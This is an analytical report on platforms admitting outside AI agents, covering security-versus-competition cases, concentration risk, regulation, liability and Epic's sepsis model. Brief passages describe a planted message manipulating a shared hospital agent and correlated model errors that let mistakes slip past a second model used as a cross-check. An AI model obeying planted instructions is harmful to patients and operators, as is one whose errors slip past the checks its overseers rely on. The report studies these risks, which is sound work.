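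SelfRx's part of the case is harder to explain. Its founder, Martin Hensel, declared that the company had received fewer than 100 records in total, and added, "I do not know who took those over 100,000 patient records." According to Healthcare Dive, Hensel said that SelfRx had worked with a data broker, Unit 387, but had not authorised Unit 387 or Health Gorilla to request records in its name. He also said that SelfRx never signed the contract meant to govern its connection. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against SelfRx in June, but Epic Systems still maintains in *Abuse on the interoperability networks* that someone took the records using SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory.

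If both accounts are right, more than a third of the records in the case went to someone the network could not identify. The networks treated a directory entry as proof of who was asking. A platform that admits AI agents would face the same problem if it registered the developer but could not tell which agent had sent a request, or on whose behalf.

The suit supports the claim that someone must screen the companies that connect, but it doesn't show that the dominant platform has to do it. Many of the alleged warning signs came from monitoring. For example, RavillaMed asked for thousands of records and sent few back, which is unusual for a company that treats patients. Epic Systems could see this pattern across many hospitals, whereas one hospital would have seen only the requests it received. But the network's administrators could run the same check on every implementer's clients, including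 Epic Systems' own.

Epic Systems is also a defendant in class actions that patients have brought over the same records. Some claim that its exchange network was badly designed. In August 2026 the judicial panel sent the patients' cases to one federal judge in Florida and said it intended to add Epic Systems' own suit. One question for the court is whether Epic Systems and the hospitals took adequate measures to protect the records.

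Health Gorilla calls the suit an attack on competition and argued in its motion to dismiss that the plaintiffs had bypassed a dispute process required by their contracts. Keeler replies that the contracts make an exception for urgent court orders, and that GuardDog's injunction fits it. Epic Systems may well gain if the case damages a rival, but GuardDog's admission shows that the danger was real. The case also concerns reading data and being dishonest about the purpose. None of the allegations involves a mistake by an AI agent, and GuardDog could have passed a technical security test.

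### CrowdStrike and the Windows kernel

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is the most expensive example of what can happen when a platform gives outside software deep access. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running, but a fault in the kernel stops the whole computer.

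On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack. The file referred to a 21st piece of input, but Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed this type of error from the crash reports. About 8.5 million computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services lost their systems. Geller (2026) reports that the failure cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

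Microsoft did have checks on CrowdStrike's access to the kernel. It requires companies to sign their drivers, the programs that run in the kernel, and the drivers must pass tests. But the faulty file was not a driver, so CrowdStrike could change Falcon's behaviour on millions of machines without a new test. An AI developer could create the same gap by replacing the model behind an agent that a platform had already certified. Certification protects operators from this only if it covers updates or the developer has to release them gradually.

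Microsoft partly blamed European regulators for the CrowdStrike outage. In 2009 it had promised the European Commission to give other security companies the same technical access to Windows that its own security products had. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities* concluded that Microsoft therefore could not legally keep those companies out of the Windows kernel. Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity* (2024) also partly blames public policy, and describes a trade-off between security and requiring companies to open their systems.

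The Commission rejected the blame. Stieffatre's *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout* reports that a Commission spokesperson said Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the arrangement, before or after the failure. In September the EU's top competition official added that Microsoft was free to "adapt its security infrastructure to respond to threats", according to MLex. Computer Weekly's *Why is CrowdStrike allowed to run in the Windows kernel?* relays a contrary account from David Plummer, a former Windows developer, whose sources inside Microsoft claimed that the company had built a safer interface for security products and that the 2009 promise had prevented its use.

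The Commission's argument is stronger. The promise required equal access, so Microsoft could have moved every security product out of the kernel, including its own. Apple had already done something similar on Macs, where security products get information through an interface that Apple provides and don't have to run in the kernel. The faulty file did not affect Macs. Microsoft's task was harder because Windows has to keep running much older software. CrowdStrike's quality control was also at fault, since Linux servers running its software had reportedly suffered a similar problem in April 2024, and Microsoft's promise did not apply to Linux.

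Microsoft later took roughly this course. Four months after the failure, it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which includes a way for security products to run in user mode, where ordinary programs run. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised to give selected partners a trial version that July. By March 2026, according to Geller, about a dozen security companies were working closely with Microsoft on the design. Microsoft announced in *What's next* (2026) that the user-mode platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

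Rival security companies had reasons to be wary of Microsoft. When it restricted access to the kernel in Windows Vista in the 2000s, it also built in its own security product, which customers couldn't turn off. Stratechery quotes a protest from that time and recounts how the security company Symantec complained to EU regulators. The rivalry continued after 2024. In Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), the security company ESET supported changes provided they did not weaken security or limit customers' choice, and insisted that kernel access remain an option. A critic quoted in BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* thinks the initiative is closer to strategic positioning than to responding to a widespread technical need.

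Leaving the kernel also has a security cost. Geller's sources describe it in some detail:

- A kernel driver can learn that a program is starting and stop it before it does anything. A product in user mode finds out afterwards, which may be too late if the malicious program finishes quickly.
- Malicious software in user mode has the same powers as a security product running there, so it has a better chance of disabling it.
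- Requests from user mode take longer, and customers may turn off protection that slows their computers.

The change therefore gives up some protection against attackers in exchange for protection against crashes, a trade operators may prefer. Its effect on competition depends on whether Microsoft's own product, Defender, makes the same move. If Defender kept powers in the kernel that its rivals had lost, Microsoft's control of Windows would give customers a reason to choose it. The early signs are fairly good. *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (Maldonado, 2026) mentions dates for Defender as well as for ESET and Falcon. Microsoft describes the new platform as reducing reliance on the kernel, and it told CRN in 2025 that companies that need kernel access would keep it (CRN's *Microsoft Says It Is ‘Committed To Ensuring A Level Playing Field’*).

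Microsoft also sets conditions for the roughly 100 companies in its security partner programme. They must test how they would respond to an incident and release updates gradually, so that a bad file reaches a few computers before it reaches millions. David Weston, the Microsoft executive responsible, acknowledged in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that the company competes with these partners. Requiring gradual release places little burden on a competent rival and would have greatly reduced the harm from the July 2024 outage, so it is a better model for admitting AI agents than a ban.

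### Car dealers and the security argument

Platforms sometimes give security reasons for a restriction that also removes a competitor. CDK Global and its rival Reynolds and Reynolds supply the software that most franchised American car dealers use to run their sales, repairs and accounts. Dealers also buy other products, such as marketing tools, that need data from this software. Authenticom, a small Wisconsin company, collected that data for dealers with programs that signed in using logins the dealers provided, much as budgeting apps once did with bank passwords.

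Reynolds had long tried to stop this practice. CDK allowed it until about 2015, then began to block companies like Authenticom, saying shared logins and automated access endangered dealers' data. Authenticom sued both suppliers in 2017, alleging that they had secretly agreed to shut out independent companies so that dealers and software makers would have to buy data connections from them at much higher prices.

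The security concern was reasonable, since shared logins carry the same risks as shared bank passwords. But CDK owned two companies that collected data in the same way, including from Reynolds' software. In February 2015, CDK and Reynolds signed agreements that gave CDK's companies time to wind down that access. It is hard to see why CDK had used this method on a competitor's system for years if it was too dangerous to allow. The suppliers could also have issued logins restricted to the data a dealer had chosen to share.

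Authenticom won an early order requiring both suppliers to let it in, but a federal appeals court cancelled the order in November 2017. Relying partly on *Trinko*, the court said the judge could stop an illegal agreement between the suppliers but had gone too far by making them do business with Authenticom. It did not decide whether the security reasons were genuine. CDK settled with Authenticom in 2020. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $630 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle related claims by software companies that had bought its data connections. The size of that settlement suggests CDK saw a serious risk of losing, but it doesn't prove that the security argument was a pretext.

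Two months earlier, in June 2024, criminals had attacked CDK itself with ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. CDK shut down its systems, and about 15,000 dealerships went back to paper or improvised for up to two weeks. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that dealers lost about $1 billion.

The attack shows that a supplier can restrict outsiders for years and still leave its customers exposed through its own systems. Blocking Authenticom may still have helped, since another company with logins could have been another way in. But the dealers had given up cheaper connections partly for security, and they had no way to check how much security they got in return. An operator that hears the same argument about AI agents could reasonably ask the platform for evidence about its own defences as well as the outsider's.

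### Project Glasswing

An AI company can also restrict access on safety grounds. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorgan Chase. It also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar one.

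The programme found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them. In November 2026 *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded repair, although the list may omit some repairs.

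These figures partly support Anthropic's caution, because an attacker with the same model could have used the unrepaired flaws. They also suggest that the restriction had improved safety less than the number of discoveries implies. The restriction also affected competition. CrowdStrike gained a tool that smaller security firms could not buy, and most of the well-known partners were already among the largest technology companies. Anthropic had good reason to start with the companies with the most widely used software, but hospitals and utilities that run less common software had to wait for protection.

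### Telling a safety rule from an exclusionary one

A platform's motives are usually mixed. Epic Systems can want to protect patients and also want Health Gorilla to lose. Four tests help judge the rule itself. Each also requires something of the outside developer, because a developer with a careless product has as much reason to complain of exclusion as one with a good product.

| Test | What the platform should be able to show | What the developer should be able to show |
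|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind the platform's own AI? | Its own agent meets the same requirement | The agent meets that requirement, or gives equal protection another way |
| Is the rule published? | The requirement existed in writing before the refusal | It has disclosed who runs the agent, for what purpose and with which model |
| Is the rule no wider than the risk? | A milder safeguard would not work, or would cost far more | The safeguard it proposes works in practice |
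| Can someone appeal against a refusal? | A reviewer outside the competing product team decides by a deadline | It used the procedure and answered the platform's questions |

The first test is the most revealing because a platform that passes it is bound by its own rule. A company that makes its own agent wait for a clinician's signature probably believes that the signature matters. CDK's block did badly on this test, and Microsoft's new Windows platform will do well if Defender gives up the same powers as its rivals. A platform may reasonably ask an outsider for more documents, because it can inspect its own agent more thoroughly, but the limits on errors and permissions should be the same for both.

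Platforms can fairly keep some things secret, such as the exact signals they use to detect an attack. Microsoft's partners also had to sign confidentiality agreements while they worked on the Windows change. But neither example justifies keeping the conditions for admission secret. A developer can't design an agent to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and a platform with a private standard can adjust it whenever a strong competitor applies. SAP's guidance on AI agents is public, but SAP can change it, so publishing it only partly solves these problems.

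Judging whether a rule is too broad takes more technical knowledge. One way is to look for a milder safeguard that already works elsewhere, such as the Mac's interface for security software. By this test, SAP's clause on AI agents is too broad because it covers reading data as well as writing it. But milder safeguards can cost a lot to run, an argument that helped Apple in its court case with Epic Games.

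In an emergency, such as when attackers are using stolen tokens, the platform has to cut off the product at once and hear the developer's appeal afterwards. Outside emergencies, a deadline for deciding appeals matters as much as the right to appeal, because a startup that waits a year for an answer may have closed by the time it wins.

The reviewer also has to be independent, which is difficult in a small industry. Health Gorilla complains that Epic Systems avoided Carequality's dispute process, while Particle Health alleges that Epic Systems used its influence there to win. A process that the largest member could dominate would not be independent, even if its decisions were sound. Carequality's decision in Particle Health's case may have been sound. An Epic Systems spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* noted that the judge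 had called Carequality's corrective plan for Particle Health "entirely reasonable". The same judge let the main monopolisation claims proceed. A platform's response to a rival's conduct can break competition law even when the platform is right about that conduct.

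## What happens when many critical services depend on one platform?

A platform that vets outside products carefully can still put its customers at risk, because they all depend on the platform itself. The faulty CrowdStrike file and the attack on CDK each stopped thousands of organisations at once. An operator choosing a supplier mostly considers how likely that supplier is to fail, but the risk to a country also depends on how many of its hospitals or banks would fail together.

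### Average risk and shared risk

Suppose 100 hospitals each run a separate system with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. On average, one hospital's system fails each year. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million.

Now suppose all 100 hospitals use one supplier, which also has a 1% chance of failing. The average is still one hospital failure a year, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once. Each hospital faces the same risk as before, so none has a reason of its own to avoid the shared supplier. The region does, because ambulances can go to neighbouring hospitals when one hospital's system fails, but not when every system fails.

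The table uses an invented rule that harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals that fail together, so twice as many failures do four times the damage. One hospital failing alone counts as a harm of 1.

| Arrangement, with a 1% yearly chance of failure for each supplier | Chance that ten or more hospitals fail | Chance that all 100 fail | Average yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate suppliers | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero | 2 |
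| Ten suppliers with 10 hospitals each | 9.6% | Practically zero | 11 |
| Four suppliers with 25 hospitals each | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 26 |
| One supplier | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Going from one supplier to four removes about three quarters of the harm. To do as well as 100 separate suppliers, a single supplier would have to cut its chance of failure from 1% to about 0.02%. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, all four arrangements would score 1, and hospitals should choose the safest supplier.

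A clean record is weak evidence that a supplier is unlikely to fail, because even one with a 5% chance of failing each year has a better than one in three chance of going 20 years without a failure.

### The monoculture debate

A monoculture is a crop of a single variety, which one disease can destroy. Geer, in *Monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to software, in 1997. The best-known argument against software monoculture is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), which was directed at Microsoft. Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States.

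Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares, such as a second server. It protects well against random faults but does little against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because the spare has the same flaw as the original. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities. Containing such an attack requires diversity, which means using different kinds of software.

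They also blame Microsoft's control of integration points. They say Microsoft tied its applications to Windows through complex, undocumented interfaces that it could change at will and rivals could not use, which locked customers in and preserved the monoculture. They argue that Microsoft should not be able to impose new restrictions on customers and present them as the solution to its security problems. DSAG's objection to SAP's clause on AI agents is a milder version of the same complaint.

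The paper was published by a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft for years. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a security risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". Geer lost his job at the security consultancy @Stake after the paper came out.

Supporters of large suppliers reasonably argue that security has economies of scale. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, says it repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, and few rural clinics could watch for attacks around the clock. A hundred separate systems also give attackers more chances to find a weak one. If each separate system were three times as likely to fail as a shared one, an average of three hospitals a year would lose service instead of one. Under the square rule, failures of the separate systems would still do less harm, about 12 against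 100, but each patient would be more likely to face an outage.

A single supplier can also build some diversity into its own product. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code, so an attack that worked on one computer might fail on another. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer saw the company's direction as "total vindication". Scrambling protects against some kinds of attack, but not against a faulty update that the supplier sends to every machine.

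### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, a company that passes insurance claims, prescriptions and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. UnitedHealth bought it in 2022, after the Justice Department sued to block the purchase and lost.

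On 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to enter a portal that gave staff remote access, and nine days later they encrypted Change Healthcare's systems. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the US Senate that the portal did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). UnitedHealth disconnected its data centres and paid a $22 million ransom, according to CBS News.

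In the AHA's March survey of about 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported a financial effect, 74% reported an effect on patient care, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. The survey may overstate the harm, because the association was in dispute with UnitedHealth over who had to notify patients and the worst-hit hospitals may have been more likely to respond. But the US health department also called the disruption a "direct threat to critically needed patient care" (HHS, 2024). *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers' Data* (PYMNTS) reports department data showing that the attack affected the information of 192.7 million people, more than half the population.

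The department opened a privacy investigation before the company had reported the breach. It had published no findings when NetSec.news' *190 Million Healthcare Records Compromised in Change Healthcare Cyberattack* covered the case, so the fullest account of the cause comes from UnitedHealth. That account weakens the argument that larger companies provide better security. UnitedHealth had revenue of about $372 billion in 2023 and could bring in experts from Google, Microsoft and Amazon within hours, yet one of its subsidiaries had left out a basic login check. A small clearinghouse might have made the same mistake, but fewer hospitals would have depended on it.

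Competitors helped the system recover. Witty testified that UnitedHealth moved transactions to Change Healthcare's rivals, and that 99% of the pharmacies Change had served could process claims again by 7 March. Medical claims took until about the end of April to return to near-normal levels. UnitedHealth advanced more than $6.5 billion in early payments and loans to keep providers operating. But hospitals found it hard to switch on their own. In Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*, 67% of those surveyed called changing clearinghouses difficult or very difficult.

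An alternative supplier is much more useful in an emergency if the operator has already connected to it. A platform that refuses to connect outside AI agents therefore removes a possible fallback as well as a competitor. If the platform's own agent failed, a hospital with a second agent already working could keep booking patients, provided the platform's APIs were still running.

### The stolen Microsoft key

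In May and June 2023, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange Online accounts at 22 organisations and read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts, linked the hackers to China and examined how they got in.

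When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. But Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after an outage, and had not finished building an automatic method. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw made the system accept it for company and government accounts.

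Together, the two failures gave the hackers access to essentially any account on the service, anywhere in the world. The 22 victims were therefore only the ones the spies were interested in, and the key could have given them access to many more. A criminal group with the same key might have attacked every customer.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. This suggests that Microsoft's size and importance were not enough to make it match its competitors' security. The finding does not support the idea that small suppliers are safer, because those competitors were also large.

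The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its staff had written an alert that used a log of who had opened which mailboxes, which only customers with a premium licence could see. The board recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for security logs. Operators of AI agents also need logs, since a hospital can't catch a platform's mistakes without records of what the platform's agent did.

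Microsoft also failed its customers in how it explained the breach. In September 2023 it published a probable account of how the hackers had obtained the key, but soon learned that it had no evidence for an important part of that account. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had questioned it repeatedly. When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how the key had been stolen.

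### One agent in every hospital

A platform that allows only its own AI agent adds another component that its customers share. If Epic Systems' agent, Emmie, were the only one able to move appointments in Epic's software, every hospital using Emmie would rely on the same model, instructions and updates. A planted message that manipulated Emmie at one hospital would probably work at the others.

Errors of this kind may go unnoticed for longer than a crash. Suppose the agent misreads one unusual type of request and books the wrong appointment about once a month at each hospital. Each hospital would see about 12 wrong bookings a year and might blame its staff. Across 500 hospitals, there would be about 6,000. The platform could spot the pattern and correct the agent everywhere at once, but only if it looked for such patterns and had no reason to play them down.

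An older kind of AI shows how a flaw in one company's product can affect many hospitals at once. Epic Systems supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic Systems disputed the study, and later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Local training also reduces the chance that every hospital misses the same kinds of patients, because the model then differs between hospitals.

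Financial regulators have similar worries about shared models. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026), which covers a speech by European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde, reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. One danger is that firms relying on similar models will react in the same way. This is more a warning about the future than a measured effect, since most banks still give AI little autonomy.

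### Do different models make different mistakes?

Admitting several agents would help less if their models made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on standard tests and on screening job applicants. On one of the tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

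*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy. An earlier study of systems that handle text, images and speech, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023), found that some people got a wrong result from every available system. A patient in that position would not benefit if the hospital changed agents. Improvements to individual systems rarely reduced the number of such people.

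A safety check that compares two models catches fewer errors when the models tend to fail on the same cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital uses a second model to review each change and stops any on which the two disagree. Each model is wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4 cases out of 10,000, and they would give the same wrong answer in one or two of those. If the second model is instead wrong in half of the cases where the first is, both are wrong in 100 cases out of 10,000. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, 60 errors pass the check.

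The studies mostly used questions with fixed answers, and an agent making a booking can fail in many other ways. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes may fall even while they make up a larger proportion of the total. Human programmers make shared mistakes too, because difficult cases tend to be difficult for everyone. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

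Using several suppliers would still protect operators against an outage, a stolen key or a bad update at one of them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that different models can run on the same cloud service or the same make of chip, so this protection may be weaker than the number of brands suggests. A different kind of check will probably do more to prevent harm from misread requests than a second model would. For example, a fixed rule could stop any agent from cancelling more than a few appointments an hour.

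### Supervising the suppliers

Financial regulators now supervise some shared suppliers directly. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their technology risks and keep a register of their supplier contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use those registers to identify critical suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) lists the criteria as a supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it.

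In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP and the bank software supplier FIS. Each company has a lead overseer that can demand information, inspect the company and issue recommendations. A company can face penalties for obstructing this work, but it may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can then order financial firms to suspend their use of the service.

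These powers have limits. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, about 30 supervisors were expected to cover the 19 companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the EU will have over cloud providers, since the list names some of them only through European subsidiaries. Shared suppliers are also not the only source of technology failures. In the first annual report under the act, outside companies caused about a third of them (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). This count treats a fault at one bank the same as a fault at hundreds, so it can't show how much concentration matters.

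Britain has a similar regime, also in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators then set rules for it. They can direct the supplier to do something or stop doing it, which is a stronger power than making recommendations. But in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. The same month, the British and EU authorities agreed to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

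OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but EU officials indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that companies like them would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that some AI companies have expressed interest in joining, but that the officials gave no timetable.

Neither regime gives an outside developer a right to connect. Both mainly concern whether a supplier's service keeps running, so a platform could pass every inspection while admitting only its own agents. DORA lets an overseer make recommendations about a supplier's contract terms where they could create a single point of failure. SAP's clause on AI agents is a contract term of a designated supplier, so an overseer could ask whether it leaves banks dependent on Joule. There is no public sign that one has. Under DORA, overseers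 must also look at data portability and interoperability, but the aim is to let a bank leave its supplier, whereas an outside agent needs a connection while the bank stays.

Supervision could even make platforms more restrictive. If a supplier must show an overseer how it manages risk, connecting fewer outside products makes that easier. The overseer is also more likely to criticise the supplier for a breach through a rival's agent than for refusing connections and leaving its customers with one agent. To correct this, overseers would have to ask about the risks of refusing connections as well as the risks of allowing them.

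Suppliers to hospitals, power companies and water companies mostly don't face this kind of supervision. A British bill introduced in November 2025 proposed letting regulators designate critical suppliers in those sectors too, but its purpose is cyber security, not access.

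## Who is responsible when an AI system the platform admitted does harm?

Regulators can make a bank stop using a failing supplier, but that doesn't help someone an AI agent has already harmed. The injured person has to find out who made the mistake. Four parties may share the blame: the AI developer, the platform that admitted the system, the operator that switched it on and the professional who relied on it.

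### One wrong prescription

Suppose a hospital uses an outside developer's agent to prepare repeat prescriptions. A patient who takes a blood thinner asks for more tablets. A specialist lowered the dose last month, but the old dose is still in the medication list, and the agent copies it into a draft order. A doctor signs the draft along with 40 others at the end of the day. The patient takes the higher dose and has a serious bleed.

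| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What contracts usually make it bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside developer | The agent's instructions, tests and steps, but often not what happened to the patient | The agent, at every hospital | Claims from the hospital up to a limit, and claims against the platform |
| Platform | Each request from the agent and what the EHR returned, at every hospital | The agent's connection or write access, at every hospital | Very little for outside products |
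| Hospital | The order, the injury and any complaints | The agent, at that hospital | Responsibility for how its staff use the software |
| Doctor | The draft, and the full record if the doctor opens it | This one order | Little directly, but the doctor has a professional duty to check |

In the United States, a patient harmed by the system would normally sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence. Software contracts often limit the developer's liability to about a year's fees, though a large hospital may negotiate better terms. If a court awarded $1 million and the hospital had paid the developer $60,000 that year, the hospital could recover up to $60,000 from the developer and would have to cover the rest itself or through its insurer.

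The platform is better protected, because terms like those of Epic Systems pass this liability to the outside developer. EHR suppliers have also long limited what their own customers can claim. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that left hospitals and clinicians responsible even for errors in the software, on the theory that a trained professional should catch them. Some contracts also stopped hospitals from telling others about faults. Since 2020, federal certification rules have barred certified suppliers from imposing most restrictions on such disclosures.

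The doctor has the least information. Checking every draft properly means opening 40 records, which takes much of the time the hospital hoped to save. A careful doctor who corrects this order still can't tell that the agent mishandles every recently changed dose. The platform could discover this by comparing the agent's drafts with doctors' corrections at many hospitals, but its contracts give it little reason to do so.

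The platform may also have caused the error. If its API returned the old dose without marking it as replaced, the agent could not have detected the error. The developer would then need the platform's log to defend itself, and the platform may be a competitor. If the platform had supplied the agent, one company would hold both the agent's and the platform's records and would be investigating its own product.

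### The Epic Systems sepsis model

The best-documented example of a platform judging its own AI is Epic Systems' sepsis model. The first version, released in 2018, used data in the hospital record to score each patient from 0 to 100, and hospitals chose the score that would trigger an alert.

Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Epic Systems had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

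*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert setting the researchers tested, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or two thirds, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The patients it could have helped most were those to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and it found just 183 of these, or 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

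Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic Systems disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used clinical signs. Epic's figure could therefore be accurate and still mislead a hospital that wanted early warning of illness.

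The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model may have received credit for predictions that repeated the doctor's suspicion.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's scores in later outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is strong. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. A cancer centre therefore could not judge how well the model would work there from a single accuracy figure provided by the supplier.

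Epic Systems replaced the model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own records. The company had therefore accepted two of the main criticisms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems.

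| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | Version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in outside tests | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| AUC reported by Epic Systems | 0.76–0.83 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Share of sepsis patients flagged | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

In the 2026 study, the researchers set the alert level at each site so that both versions flagged 60% of sepsis patients, which makes the last row a fair comparison. Version 2 did better at every site, and this time the company's figures were consistent with the outside results. But most alerts were still false. The score needed to flag 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

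The test also left out some patients. Version 2 can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, and Epic Systems advises against using its scores then. This exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis patients at Michigan. The model flagged 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis patients there. All four health systems had trained the model on their own data, so the results don't show how it performs without local training. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

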